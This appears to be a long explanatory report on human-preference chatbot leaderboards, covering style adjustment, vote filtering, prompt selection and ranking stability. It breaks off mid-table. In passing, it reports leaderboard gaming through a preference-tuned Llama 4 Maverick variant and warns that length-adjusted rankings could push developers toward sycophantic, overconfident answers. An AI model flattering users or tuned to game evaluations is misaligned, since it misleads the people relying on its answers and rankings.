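Controlling for length, the French estimate for bold text was 11.0% higher odds, or 0.104 in log-odds. The corresponding LMSYS coefficient from 2024 was 0.019. The two are on different scales because Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences and LMSYS divided the difference by the sum, so the larger French figure doesn't mean that French voters care five times as much about bold text.

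No fixed factor converts the plain difference in length into the ratio of that difference to the combined length. In a battle between answers of 1,000 and 1,200 tokens, the difference is 200 and the ratio is 0.09. In a battle between answers of 50 and 150 tokens, the difference is only 100 but the ratio is 0.50. An analyst who switches measures therefore changes which battles count as lopsided, as well as the units.

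Two studies that use the same ratio can report different coefficients because each standardizes over its own battles. The coefficient is the effect of one unit of the ratio multiplied by the ratio's standard deviation. Suppose voters on two sites respond identically, and a ratio of 0.3 always adds 0.25 to the log-odds. If the standard deviation is 0.3 on one site and 0.15 on the other, the coefficients will be 0.25 and 0.125. A site whose models vary more in answer length will have a larger coefficient even if its voters like long answers no more than voters on the other site do. Counting characters instead of tokens, as Wu and colleagues did, matters less. If every token had four characters, the ratio would be the same either way.

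A fair comparison of voters would require running the same regression, with features in the same units, on both sets of votes. Comparing how far models moved in the rankings is easier, although the number of places a model moves depends on how many models are ranked.

| Platform and adjustment | Models | Largest move | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compar:IA, formatting | 116 | 24 places | 21% |
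| Compar:IA, formatting, length and language | 116 | 48 places | 41% |
| SEAL Showdown, length, formatting and loading time | 13 | 3 places | 23% |
| MedArena, length, formatting and citations | 12 | 2 places | 17% |
| RSI Arena, length and formatting, either round | 11 | 2 places | 18% |

A move of two places in RSI Arena covers about the same share of the list as a move of 24 places on Compar:IA. The comparison is rough because Scale AI ranks a model by how many others are clearly ahead of it, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. But it helps explain why studies with a dozen models tend to report stable rankings, while adjustments on large public leaderboards seem dramatic.

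### Which ranking does Arena show?

Arena introduced the style-adjusted ranking in August 2024 as an alternative to its default ranking. In the adjusted ranking, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena made the adjusted ranking the default for text in May 2025, so a model's default ranks from before and after that month are not comparable.

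Arena launched its web-search leaderboard on 6 August 2025. On 26 August it made the raw ranking the default there, the opposite of its choice for text, while it studied how style's effects differ in search. Arena's changelog, which runs to 26 October 2026, lists no later reversal of either default.

Arena does not adjust its search ranking for style, but has corrected it for position and same-company bias since May 2026. Huang and colleagues instead excluded web-search battles from their ratings, reasoning that answers that draw on web pages and cite them have a distinct style. This left 795 of the 1,291 valid votes from their first round.

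### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, when Arena still showed the raw ranking by default, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labeled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The public release lacked the leaderboard version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

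LMArena responded that Meta should have made clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It also published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to test the public release and changed its rules for developers. The public release then ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*).

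The submitted version also fell when Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emoji together in Arena's *sentiment control* analysis. The emoji coefficient was close to zero and slightly negative, so length, formatting and tone must account for nearly all of the fall, even though people remember the version for its emoji.

Style adjustment lowered the submitted version's rank by reanalyzing its votes, while the public release ranked lower because people were voting on a different model. No adjustment of the submitted version's votes could have reliably predicted the public release's rank, because tuning a model for human preference may change what it says as well as how it says it. LMArena had to put the public release into battles to find out how people rated it.

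Private testing can inflate a score even if every version of a model writes in the same style. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined undisclosed testing on Arena and the selective reporting of its results. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with an interval of ±10 points, and publishes only the best result. On average, that result will be about 8 points too high through luck alone, enough to raise a model roughly five places near the top of Arena's late-November list. New votes reduce this error because the developer did not use them to choose the version. In September 2025 Arena began marking scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until a model had collected enough votes after its public release.

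## Is style a bias to remove or part of a good answer?

Whether style adjustment improves a ranking depends on why long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. In the first round of RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues counted 999 votes that picked a winner between two answers of unequal length. The longer answer won 72% of them. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when more than 6.7 times as long. At least three explanations fit this pattern, and adjustment has a different effect under each.

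### Three explanations for the same votes

Style may sway voters regardless of content. A voter who skims two answers may take length and bold text as signs of effort and pick the answer that looks more thorough without checking it. LMSYS illustrated this concern with one model whose answers are correct but terse and another whose answers are long and flowery but weaker in content. If the analyst wants to know which model's content people prefer, adjusting for style removes an error.

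Better models may also write longer answers because they include more useful information. An answer that lists twelve things to check on a used car takes more words than one that lists five. Voters who pick the longer answer want the seven extra checks rather than the length itself, so adjusting for length removes credit that the model earned.

Finally, a clear layout may be useful in itself. A cook can find step six faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph with the same words. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which pooled 103 studies of teaching materials with 12,201 participants. Headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average and reduced learners' reported mental effort. Studying is a different task from choosing between chatbots, but the result suggests that layout is more than decoration. If layout helps, adjusting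 for it changes the question from which answer people prefer to which they would prefer if both had the same layout.

### When the extra length is the explanation

Suppose a user asks whether a price that falls by 20% and then rises by 20% ends up where it started. A short correct answer is "No, it ends up 4% lower." A longer answer also shows that 100 falls to 80, a fifth of 80 is 16, and 80 plus 16 is 96. LMSYS cited step-by-step explanations like this one as a case where length and quality may rise together.

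Suppose also that models A and B always reach the right conclusion, that A shows its working in 80% of answers and B in 20%, and that voters care about nothing else. Working adds one unit of relative length. When only one model shows it, that model wins about 62% of the time, a log-odds advantage of 0.5. A thousand battles would come out roughly like this:

| Who shows the working | Battles | Length difference (A − B) | A wins |
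|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 640 | +1 | 398 |
| Both or neither | 320 | 0 | 160 |
| Only B | 40 | −1 | 15 |

A wins 573 battles, for a raw lead of 51 points. The adjusted regression controls for length but not for whether an answer shows its working, so it gives a length coefficient of about 0.5. A's adjusted lead is about zero, even though it shows its working four times as often and voters cared only about that.

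If A had restated the question in a paragraph instead of showing the working, and voters simply favored longer answers, the numbers in the table, the coefficient and both rankings would all stay the same. The adjusted result would be right in this case, because A's only advantage would be padding.

An analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from these votes and lengths alone. They would need another measurement, such as whether each answer shows its working, and enough battles in which the longer answer is not the one that shows its working.

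### Why model terms do not settle it

In both versions of the example, the regression already estimates a separate strength for each model. This removes a lot of misleading association, as the French estimate for bold text showed.

But a single model's answers also differ in content. A model may write more when it knows the subject well, and less when it misunderstands the question or declines to answer. Zilinskas and colleagues say they did not measure correctness, refusals or prompt difficulty. Any of these can affect both an answer's style and the vote.

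The researchers ran several checks on their data, and the results fit more than one explanation:

- Models that format more have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation falls to 0.46 after adjustment. Abler models may format more, or voters may overrate models that format.
- Bold text went with 20.3% higher odds of winning among low-rated models and 13.5% among high-rated ones, as it would if voters relied on looks when the content was weak. Headers showed the opposite order, at 10.5% and 13.7%. The same votes also determined which models counted as low-rated.
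- In the battles where the raw and adjusted ratings favor different models, the winning answer had more formatting 51.6% of the time and the losing answer 40.9%. Formatting and votes still go together in these battles, but the figures don't show why.

### Scoring a model at a style it never uses

An adjusted score is partly a prediction of how people would judge answers that nobody has seen. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model formats its answers in a distinctive way. ChatGPT tended to bold the key points in numbered lists and add headers, while Claude used plainer lists.

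Suppose one model always answers in about 60 tokens and its rivals always use about 500. Voters never saw 500-token answers from the shorter model, so an analyst who scores it at equal length has to assume that they would reward its extra tokens at the same rate as other models', and that this rate is constant from 60 to 500 tokens. The analyst also has to assume that the model's advantage or disadvantage in content would stay the same at the new length. But the extra tokens could be padding, or they could add useful detail that the short answers left out, in which case the model might improve more than the regression predicts.

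RSI Arena came close to testing this with the DeepSeek-trained chatbot, whose median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the rounds. Its benchmark results improved by only 4% of the distance between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. If only the length of its answers had changed and the first adjustment had been accurate, its adjusted rating should have stayed about 207 points below NVIDIA Instruct's, but the gap shrank to 35 points.

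The first adjustment may have corrected too little for the chatbot's very short answers, or the fuller answers may have helped users in ways the benchmarks did not measure. The two rounds also had different questions and voters. Either way, the first-round adjusted score poorly predicted how people would rate the chatbot once it wrote longer answers.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks?

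If style mostly misleads voters, removing its influence might bring a ranking closer to tests with answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with benchmark results collected by the research group Epoch AI. They used the same 127,092 battles for each version and matched a model to a benchmark result only if the result was for the same build.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings have the same order and 0 means they have no relation. The first benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is a broad measure of ability. The others cover narrower areas such as science, mathematics and programming.

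| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
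| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw ranking with all seven benchmarks, but the 95% interval for the difference included zero every time. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the interval ran from −0.079 to 0.054. The fully adjusted ranking agreed less well than the raw ranking with six benchmarks and better with Aider Polyglot, and again every interval included zero.

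The seven benchmarks share many models and test related abilities, so their seven results in the same direction count for far fewer than seven separate tests. Such agreement could therefore arise by chance more easily than seven fair coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 128 chance. Still, for the 38 models in the broad index, the results make a large improvement from formatting adjustment unlikely.

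The Epoch index can't be used to check whether the largest moves on the live site were corrections, because the models that made them, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, had no match in it. Neither did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The adjusted order fits many people's expectation that GPT-5.3 would beat Mistral Medium, but that expectation is not independent evidence. For two models that did have a match, the adjusted order is the reverse of the index's. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155 on the index and Gemini 2.5 Flash 140, yet the site ranked Flash higher both before adjustment (5th against 15th) and after it (12th against 27th).

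A lower correlation would not prove that adjustment removes quality, either. If voters reward bold text for no good reason, and developers happen to train the most capable models to use a lot of it, the raw ranking would match the benchmarks partly by coincidence. Removing the bias would then weaken the match. If layout does help readers, a test that checks only the final answer doesn't measure that benefit.

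By contrast, formatting adjustment brought the French ranking slightly closer to rankings based on other people's votes. This held for all four LMArena rankings in the comparison, two raw and two adjusted, though the intervals for these changes also included zero. In RSI Arena's first round, benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the raw ratings and 0.72 with the adjusted ones. In the second round, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.30, but with ten models, chance could easily produce either correlation.

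### Experiments that change only the style

A more direct test is to change an answer's style but not its content and see whether people's preferences change. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o wrote answers and then rewrote them to be longer, more structured or heavier in jargon. Rewriting can introduce other differences, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each new version to undo the style change, and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three paid raters judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority's choice counted.

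The researchers gave the same pairs to reward models, which developers train on preference judgments and then use to score a chatbot's answers during its training. The table shows how often each group preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Feature increased | Pairs with a majority choice | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89 | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | 95 | about 89.5% | 89.5% |
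| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% | 47.5% |

People disliked extra length when it added nothing, and strongly preferred more structure. The instruction for lengthening an answer was to make it longer and change nothing else, which was likely to produce padding. If voters favored length itself, the padded versions should have won. The result suggests that long answers win on Arena largely because of their content.

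This evidence has limits. The raters saw padded answers beside shorter versions of the same answers, which makes padding easy to spot, while Arena's voters compare answers with different content. The raters also had to justify their choices in writing, so they may have read more carefully than a casual visitor to Arena. The published agreement rate implies that only 14 of the 89 majority choices on length were unanimous.

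The result for structure has another problem, because the paper's printed instruction for producing the less structured version says to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about what the raters compared.

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, also found that people like lists. People and GPT-4o each wrote answers of about 250 words as a bulleted list, an essay and a news article, using the same 20 source passages per topic. For 65 topics, 420 raters compared the answers in pairs. The researchers turned the results into grades from 1 to 6:

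| Question to raters | Bullets | Essay | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Which is easier to follow? | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Which better answers the query? | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Bulleted answers had their largest advantage over essays in ease of reading, and almost none in answering the query. This would be expected if layout helps readers, but raters reported only which text seemed easier to read and took no comprehension test. The content also differed, with the bulleted answers covering more aspects of the topic and GPT-4o citing more sources in them than in its essays.

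Longer explanations can also make people trust an answer too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people a model's answers with long explanations, short ones or none, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in the same answer when its explanation was longer.

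The researchers also measured how often people gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. People did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be chance. The explanations raised trust without helping people judge correctness. This experiment measured confidence rather than preference, but it weakens the argument that a vote for the longer explanation must be a vote for a better answer.

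Other evidence comes from AI judges and reward models. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4 rejected an answer, then preferred it once it had bold text or lists. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of weakening a reward model's preference for length also made it less accurate. On prompts where people favored the longer answer, the model's failure rate more than doubled. Since people and reward models disagreed so sharply about padding, neither result is reliable evidence about human voters.

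The human evidence is limited and comes mainly from small studies with paid raters. Only Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to hold content fixed while measuring preference. LMSYS promised randomized trials of length and formatting in August 2024, and Arena's copy of the post still described them as a future plan in October 2026.

The site could easily test the effect of formatting by showing the same text with its formatting to a random half of voters and without it to the rest. Zilinskas and colleagues predict that if formatting works as a signpost, it would change more votes after a single message than in longer conversations. Length is harder to test, because cutting a good answer usually removes something useful.

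### Which ranking should a site publish?

One argument for adjusting for style by default is that length and formatting are easy to add, so a ranking that rewards them encourages developers to add more. In RSI Arena's second round, one AI agent used a reward model to choose between versions of its chatbot. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length alone did.

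However, adjusting for length might only redirect that effort. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be linked to attempts to suppress length in reward models. Developers competing on a length-adjusted leaderboard could turn to the same features. That would be worse for safety, because a flattering or overconfident answer can mislead people, while a long one wastes their time.

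Showing raw ratings by default has the advantage that they describe answers as people receive them. They require no assumption about why voters chose an answer or how a model would do at a length it never writes. After RSI Arena's second round, the adjusted ratings put NVIDIA Instruct and the chatbot trained by GPT-6 Astra almost level, at 1054 and 1061. In a short extra round, NVIDIA Instruct won 39 of the 65 battles between them and lost 18. The raw ratings, which had NVIDIA Instruct 93 points ahead, would have been more informative for someone choosing between the two chatbots as they are.

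But users can change a model's style by asking for a shorter answer or plain paragraphs, while no instruction will supply knowledge that the model lacks. For someone who plans to set the style anyway, the raw ranking is partly based on default habits that their instructions will override.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, with the adjustments fixed in advance and a clear statement of what each one removes. Readers could then see how much a model's position depends on the analysis. But many people will look only at the default, and developers can advertise whichever rank is higher. Compar:IA already offers both rankings, but shows the adjusted one unless the visitor switches.

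Separate adjustments for formatting and length would be more informative than a single one for "style". A company choosing a chatbot for a voice assistant has good reason to consult a formatting-adjusted ranking, because its customers will never see bold text or headers. Someone who reads answers on a screen may want layout to count. A length-adjusted ranking is harder to use, because the rewriting experiment suggests that much of what the adjustment removes is content.

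## What happens when prompts or votes are filtered?

Arena filters votes before computing both its raw and adjusted rankings. Its filters for unreliable votes appear to have changed the rankings little. The choice of which prompts to count matters much more and can reverse the order of leading models.

### Cleaning the votes

Deduplication is the largest filter with a published size. Many first-time visitors type "hello", and without a limit these battles would heavily influence the ranking. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes the first limit, which capped each of the roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings in various languages, at 25 copies and removed 8.6% of the votes. In July 2025 Arena extended the limit to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, which raised the share of votes removed to about 10%.

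Votes on greetings are probably weak evidence of a chatbot's ability. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025 and released to researchers. More than 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings. Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, against 72.5% of all battles, even though the two replies often hardly differed.

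Deduplication can also remove useful votes. If thousands of people ask the same question about a medicine, the repetition reflects real demand, but the rule treats it like any other repeated prompt. Deduplication can miss near-copies too, because it counts only identical prompts. Jung and colleagues found 205 copies, with small differences in wording, of a popular test question that asks how many r's are in "strawberry".

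Arena strengthened its filter for identity leaks in the same month. A voter who learns which company's model gave an answer may vote for the brand. Arena therefore uses an AI model to find conversations in which the user tries to learn this, for instance by asking "What is your name?" It discards these conversations and others associated with them, and labels less than 4% of votes as leaks. Some of the discarded questions are innocent, such as those from a Spanish learner practicing introductions. The filter also removes evidence about how honestly models describe themselves.

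In September 2025 Arena began removing the votes of people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude those who vote arbitrarily. It did not announce what test it used or how many votes it removed. Even an accurate test can flag many honest people when careless voters are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 voters are careless, and the test flags 80% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 160 careless voters and 98 honest ones, so 38% of the people it excludes will be honest. If the honest voters it flags tend to be those with unusual tastes, the filter also makes voters seem more alike than they are.

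Arena added several narrower rules that autumn. One removes requests for pictures from the text ranking, which also removes any evidence those requests gave of how models decline a task they cannot do. Another removes battles in which a model was paired with itself, which happened occasionally when Arena served the same model from two sources.

In January 2026, Arena introduced a new data pipeline that applied the filters more consistently to all votes. It reported minimal changes in the rankings, though models and leaderboards with few votes could fluctuate more. Small changes are roughly what one would expect if the removed votes resembled the rest. Removing a random tenth of the votes typically changes a score by a third of its standard error, or less than one point for a model with an interval of ±5. A filter has a larger effect only when the votes it removes favor different models from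 the votes it keeps.

Arena has also filtered the votes on one model by date. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, including those for coding and web search, using only votes cast since 1 July. Arena gave no reason in its changelog. The cut-off would make sense if the model behind the name had changed, but readers cannot check whether it had.

### Hard and expert prompts

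Arena also publishes rankings based on selected prompts. For the Hard Prompts ranking, Li and colleagues had an AI model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, check more than a million prompts against seven criteria:

- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of the criteria. The AI model only sorts the prompts, and the ranking still comes from people's votes.

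"What is cake" met one of the seven criteria, while a request for the exact quantities in a nutrient solution for growing lettuce met six. A request for the opening of a story about a man who travels back to the 1930s with an iPhone met only three, though writing it well may be difficult. Since a hard prompt can miss at most one criterion, the category leans toward technical work. The labels can also be wrong. A request for a rhyming Python script to solve "the foobar problem" met all seven criteria, including real-world application, although "foobar" is a meaningless placeholder that programmers use in examples.

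In May 2024 about 20% of prompts were hard by this definition. By November 2025 Arena put the share at about a third. Users may have begun asking harder questions, or the labeling may have changed.

Selecting only hard prompts considerably lowered the standing of some small models. In the 2024 ranking for all English prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was about level with an early version of GPT-4, but on hard prompts it fell well below that version. Claude 3 Opus also overtook the larger Llama model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on hard prompts.

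Arena Expert, introduced in November 2025, is narrower and covers only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena selects for depth of reasoning and specificity. Selection depends on what people type rather than on their credentials, so a student who pastes in a difficult exam question can qualify, even though the company describes these as prompts from expert users.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared style-adjusted rankings of 139 models on general and expert prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4.1 by 1460 to 1465 on general prompts but led by 1545 to 1440 on expert ones. By Arena's formula, Claude's expected share of wins against Grok rose from a nearly even 49% to 65%.

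LMArena also calculated each model's "expert advantage", the amount by which it does better with expert prompts than with general ones. The median was +15 points for models that reason before answering and −9 for the others. There were large exceptions. The non-reasoning version of Opus 4.5 had the highest advantage of any model, at +85, compared with +52 for its reasoning version.

Some of that +85 is probably luck, because the highest of 139 noisy advantages tends to be an overestimate. LMArena used data from 1 December 2025, only five days after it added Opus 4.5 to the leaderboard. A model with 5,000 votes would have about 275 on expert prompts. Arena gave a model with 605 votes an interval of ±25, which suggests about ±37 for 275 votes. The 105-point lead over Grok is still unlikely to be due to chance. Noise also spreads scores apart, so wider gaps among expert scores do not by themselves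 show that experts are better at distinguishing models.

### Votes from direct chats

Adding votes can change the mix of prompts as much as removing them. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. These conversations contain longer and harder prompts, more coding and more detailed instructions than standard battles. They also include earlier turns that the two models must continue.

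The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but the scores are now based on a somewhat different set of tasks. Arena also added votes from March to May retroactively, so a model's score could change slightly even if the model did not. Arena excludes battles in which the user skipped the vote, so the new votes include no ties.

With Arena's corrections for position and for a shared company, one way to write the Bradley–Terry regression is:

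ln(odds that A beats B) = (S_A − S_B) × ln(10)/400 + βd + δo

Here d is 1 for a battle that began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra advantage of appearing on the left in those battles. The value of o is 1 if only A comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a user has been planning a garden with one of Anthropic's models, and the next turn is a battle between another Anthropic model and one from Google. The Anthropic model may win because its tone matches the earlier answers. The regression estimates the average advantage of this kind as δ and removes it from the scores. But the Anthropic model may also be better at continuing the plan, which is useful to someone who uses one company's models throughout. Removing the whole advantage suits an analyst who wants to compare models regardless of how the conversation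 started.

Neither term corrects for the change in prompts. If one model is better at coding and more of the new votes are on coding prompts, its score will still rise.

### How much should each topic count?

A filter gives some battles a weight of zero and the rest a weight of one, but an analyst can also choose weights in between. Suppose model A wins 70% of its coding battles and 45% of the rest, while model B wins 55% of both. If coding makes up 30% of the battles, A wins 52.5% overall and ranks below B. If coding makes up half, A wins 57.5% and ranks above B. They tie when coding makes up 40%.

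In the data that Jung and colleagues studied, about 30% of prompts concerned programming and AI. The researchers grouped prompts by content into 400 clusters and sorted these into 53 broader topics. They then ranked models by win rate within each topic and compared these rankings with the overall ranking.

The rank correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance, applied engineering and servers, but it was 0.76 for simple factual questions, 0.70 for building the visible part of websites and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

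MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. Its win rate in mathematics was more than eight standard errors above its rate elsewhere. Across the roughly 2,800 combinations of 53 models and 53 topics, chance would seldom produce even one difference of four standard errors.

These rankings use win rates, which do not account for the strength of a model's opponents, so the exact positions are less reliable than the broad pattern. Topics with small samples also have noisier rankings, which lowers their correlation with the overall ranking. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it cannot remove all of the noise.

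Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose topics, give each a weight and see how the ranking changes. A company making a tutoring app could drop software topics and give more weight to school subjects. This makes the choice of prompts visible, though a company could also try different weights until its preferred model came first.

### Separate rankings for each language

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided the same public release of Arena votes by language, language family, task and combinations of these. They excluded battles that voters marked "both bad", which left 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes.

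Grok 4 ranked third globally but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. For the global top five, ranks within language families differed from global ranks by an average of 5 to 14 places, depending on the model. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the global ranking hides groups of voters with consistent but conflicting preferences.

Models probably do differ by language, but several of the study's figures are weak evidence for such large disagreements. Ranking 52 models means estimating 51 score differences, and some groups had barely 50 votes. In the researchers' example from Italian creative writing, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI's o3 beat an Amazon model. The software ranked all four, even though nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either in the second.

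With so few votes, a ranking can fit chance results almost perfectly. Moondra and colleagues also tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which makes a close fit likely. Rankings fitted to random groups of votes had a smaller spread of scores, but that comparison is informative only if the random groups were as small as the language groups. A better test would be to fit a ranking to half of the Arabic votes, for example, and check whether it predicted the other half better than the global ranking did.

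The researchers also report that 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out, meaning that a vote for A over B has a matching vote for B over A. This can happen without any disagreement between languages. If the better model in every pair won 64% of the time, as it would with a 100-point lead, the 36 losses in every 100 battles would cancel 36 of the wins, so 72% of the votes would cancel out even if every voter had the same chance of choosing the better model.

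Moondra and colleagues propose a small set of rankings instead of one global ranking. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. This standard is easy to meet, because any ranking with large enough gaps between its models, together with its reverse, would cover every vote.

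### Removing the two most influential votes

An analyst can also search for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena (0.003%) was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

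The method first fits the Bradley–Terry regression to all the votes. For each vote, it estimates how much the gap between two closely ranked models would change without that vote. It then removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and fits the regression again. The refit confirms any change in order, so the reported changes are real. But the method can miss changes because it only approximates each vote's effect when choosing which to remove.

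Unexpected results affect scores the most. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it. The two removed votes were surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

Removing two such losses would raise the score of a model with 5,000 battles by only about a third of a point. A change that small can alter the top rank only when the leaders are almost level. The result therefore shows that the top model may be barely ahead of the next, not that two votes can make a weak model look strong. Arena's ranks based on confidence intervals already treat many close models as tied, but Huang, Shen and colleagues found that these ranks could change too. In some datasets, removing a small share of votes left a sole leader sharing first place.

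The researchers ran the same test on other preference data and on two sports. The table shows how many votes or games they had to remove to change the leader.

| Data | Removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
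| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much harder to change than the arenas' rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its questions and expert raters explain this. The raters cannot be the whole explanation, because the leader was also hard to displace when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compared only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are harder to change when the gaps between scores are larger.

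This test looks for the most damaging of the about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from 57,477. Deduplication removes a share of votes nearly 3,000 times as large, but it selects them by how common the prompt is, regardless of which model won. A normal filter is therefore far less likely to target the votes that keep one model ahead of another.

### Is the top model really the best?

Even without filtering, a model may rank first by luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) studied this in accuracy-scored tests, using data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. To be 95% confident of including the best model, they had to list 8 to 35 candidates. They found the same kind of instability in a simulation of Chatbot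 Arena, but the percentages come from the accuracy tests.

The winner's score also tends to be too high, as with the best of several privately tested versions of a model. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this error from 173 AI systems' scores on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked the systems on that sample and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on all 500. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the differences and scaled the result down because the samples were smaller than the full test.

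The correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% of tasks solved to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resampled rankings, while the third-place system came first in 26.4%. The researchers put 13 systems in the top group. The record on this test rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked systems on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 percentage points before correction and 0.73 after.

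A similar calculation for Arena has to use the published scores and intervals. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1527 ± 10 to 1520 ± 5. If the two errors are independent and nothing else is known about the models, there is about an 89% chance that Carbon's true score is higher. The chance that Carbon is the best model on the list is lower, because another 27 models scored between 1482 and 1520, and some of them may have scored below their true level.

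## Does it matter whose votes count and how ties are scored?

Arena's voters are volunteers. By Arena's own count, more than 10 million people use the site each month, and its users have cast over 82 million votes. They sought out a site for comparing chatbots, so they probably know and care more about the technology than most people. More votes from similar users would measure their preferences more precisely, but wouldn't bring the result closer to what a whole country would prefer.

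Some platforms deliberately limit who can vote, as MedArena does with clinicians. Others take votes from people already using a chat application, as SEAL Showdown does. An analyst who wants to describe the general public's preferences can instead recruit people group by group and then reweight their votes.

### Reweighting votes to match a population

The reweighting step is called post-stratification. Suppose 1,000 people compare models A and B, and younger people turn up in far greater numbers than their share of the population:

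| Age group | Votes | Prefer A | Share of votes | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 800 | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| 45 and over | 200 | 35% | 20% | 60% |

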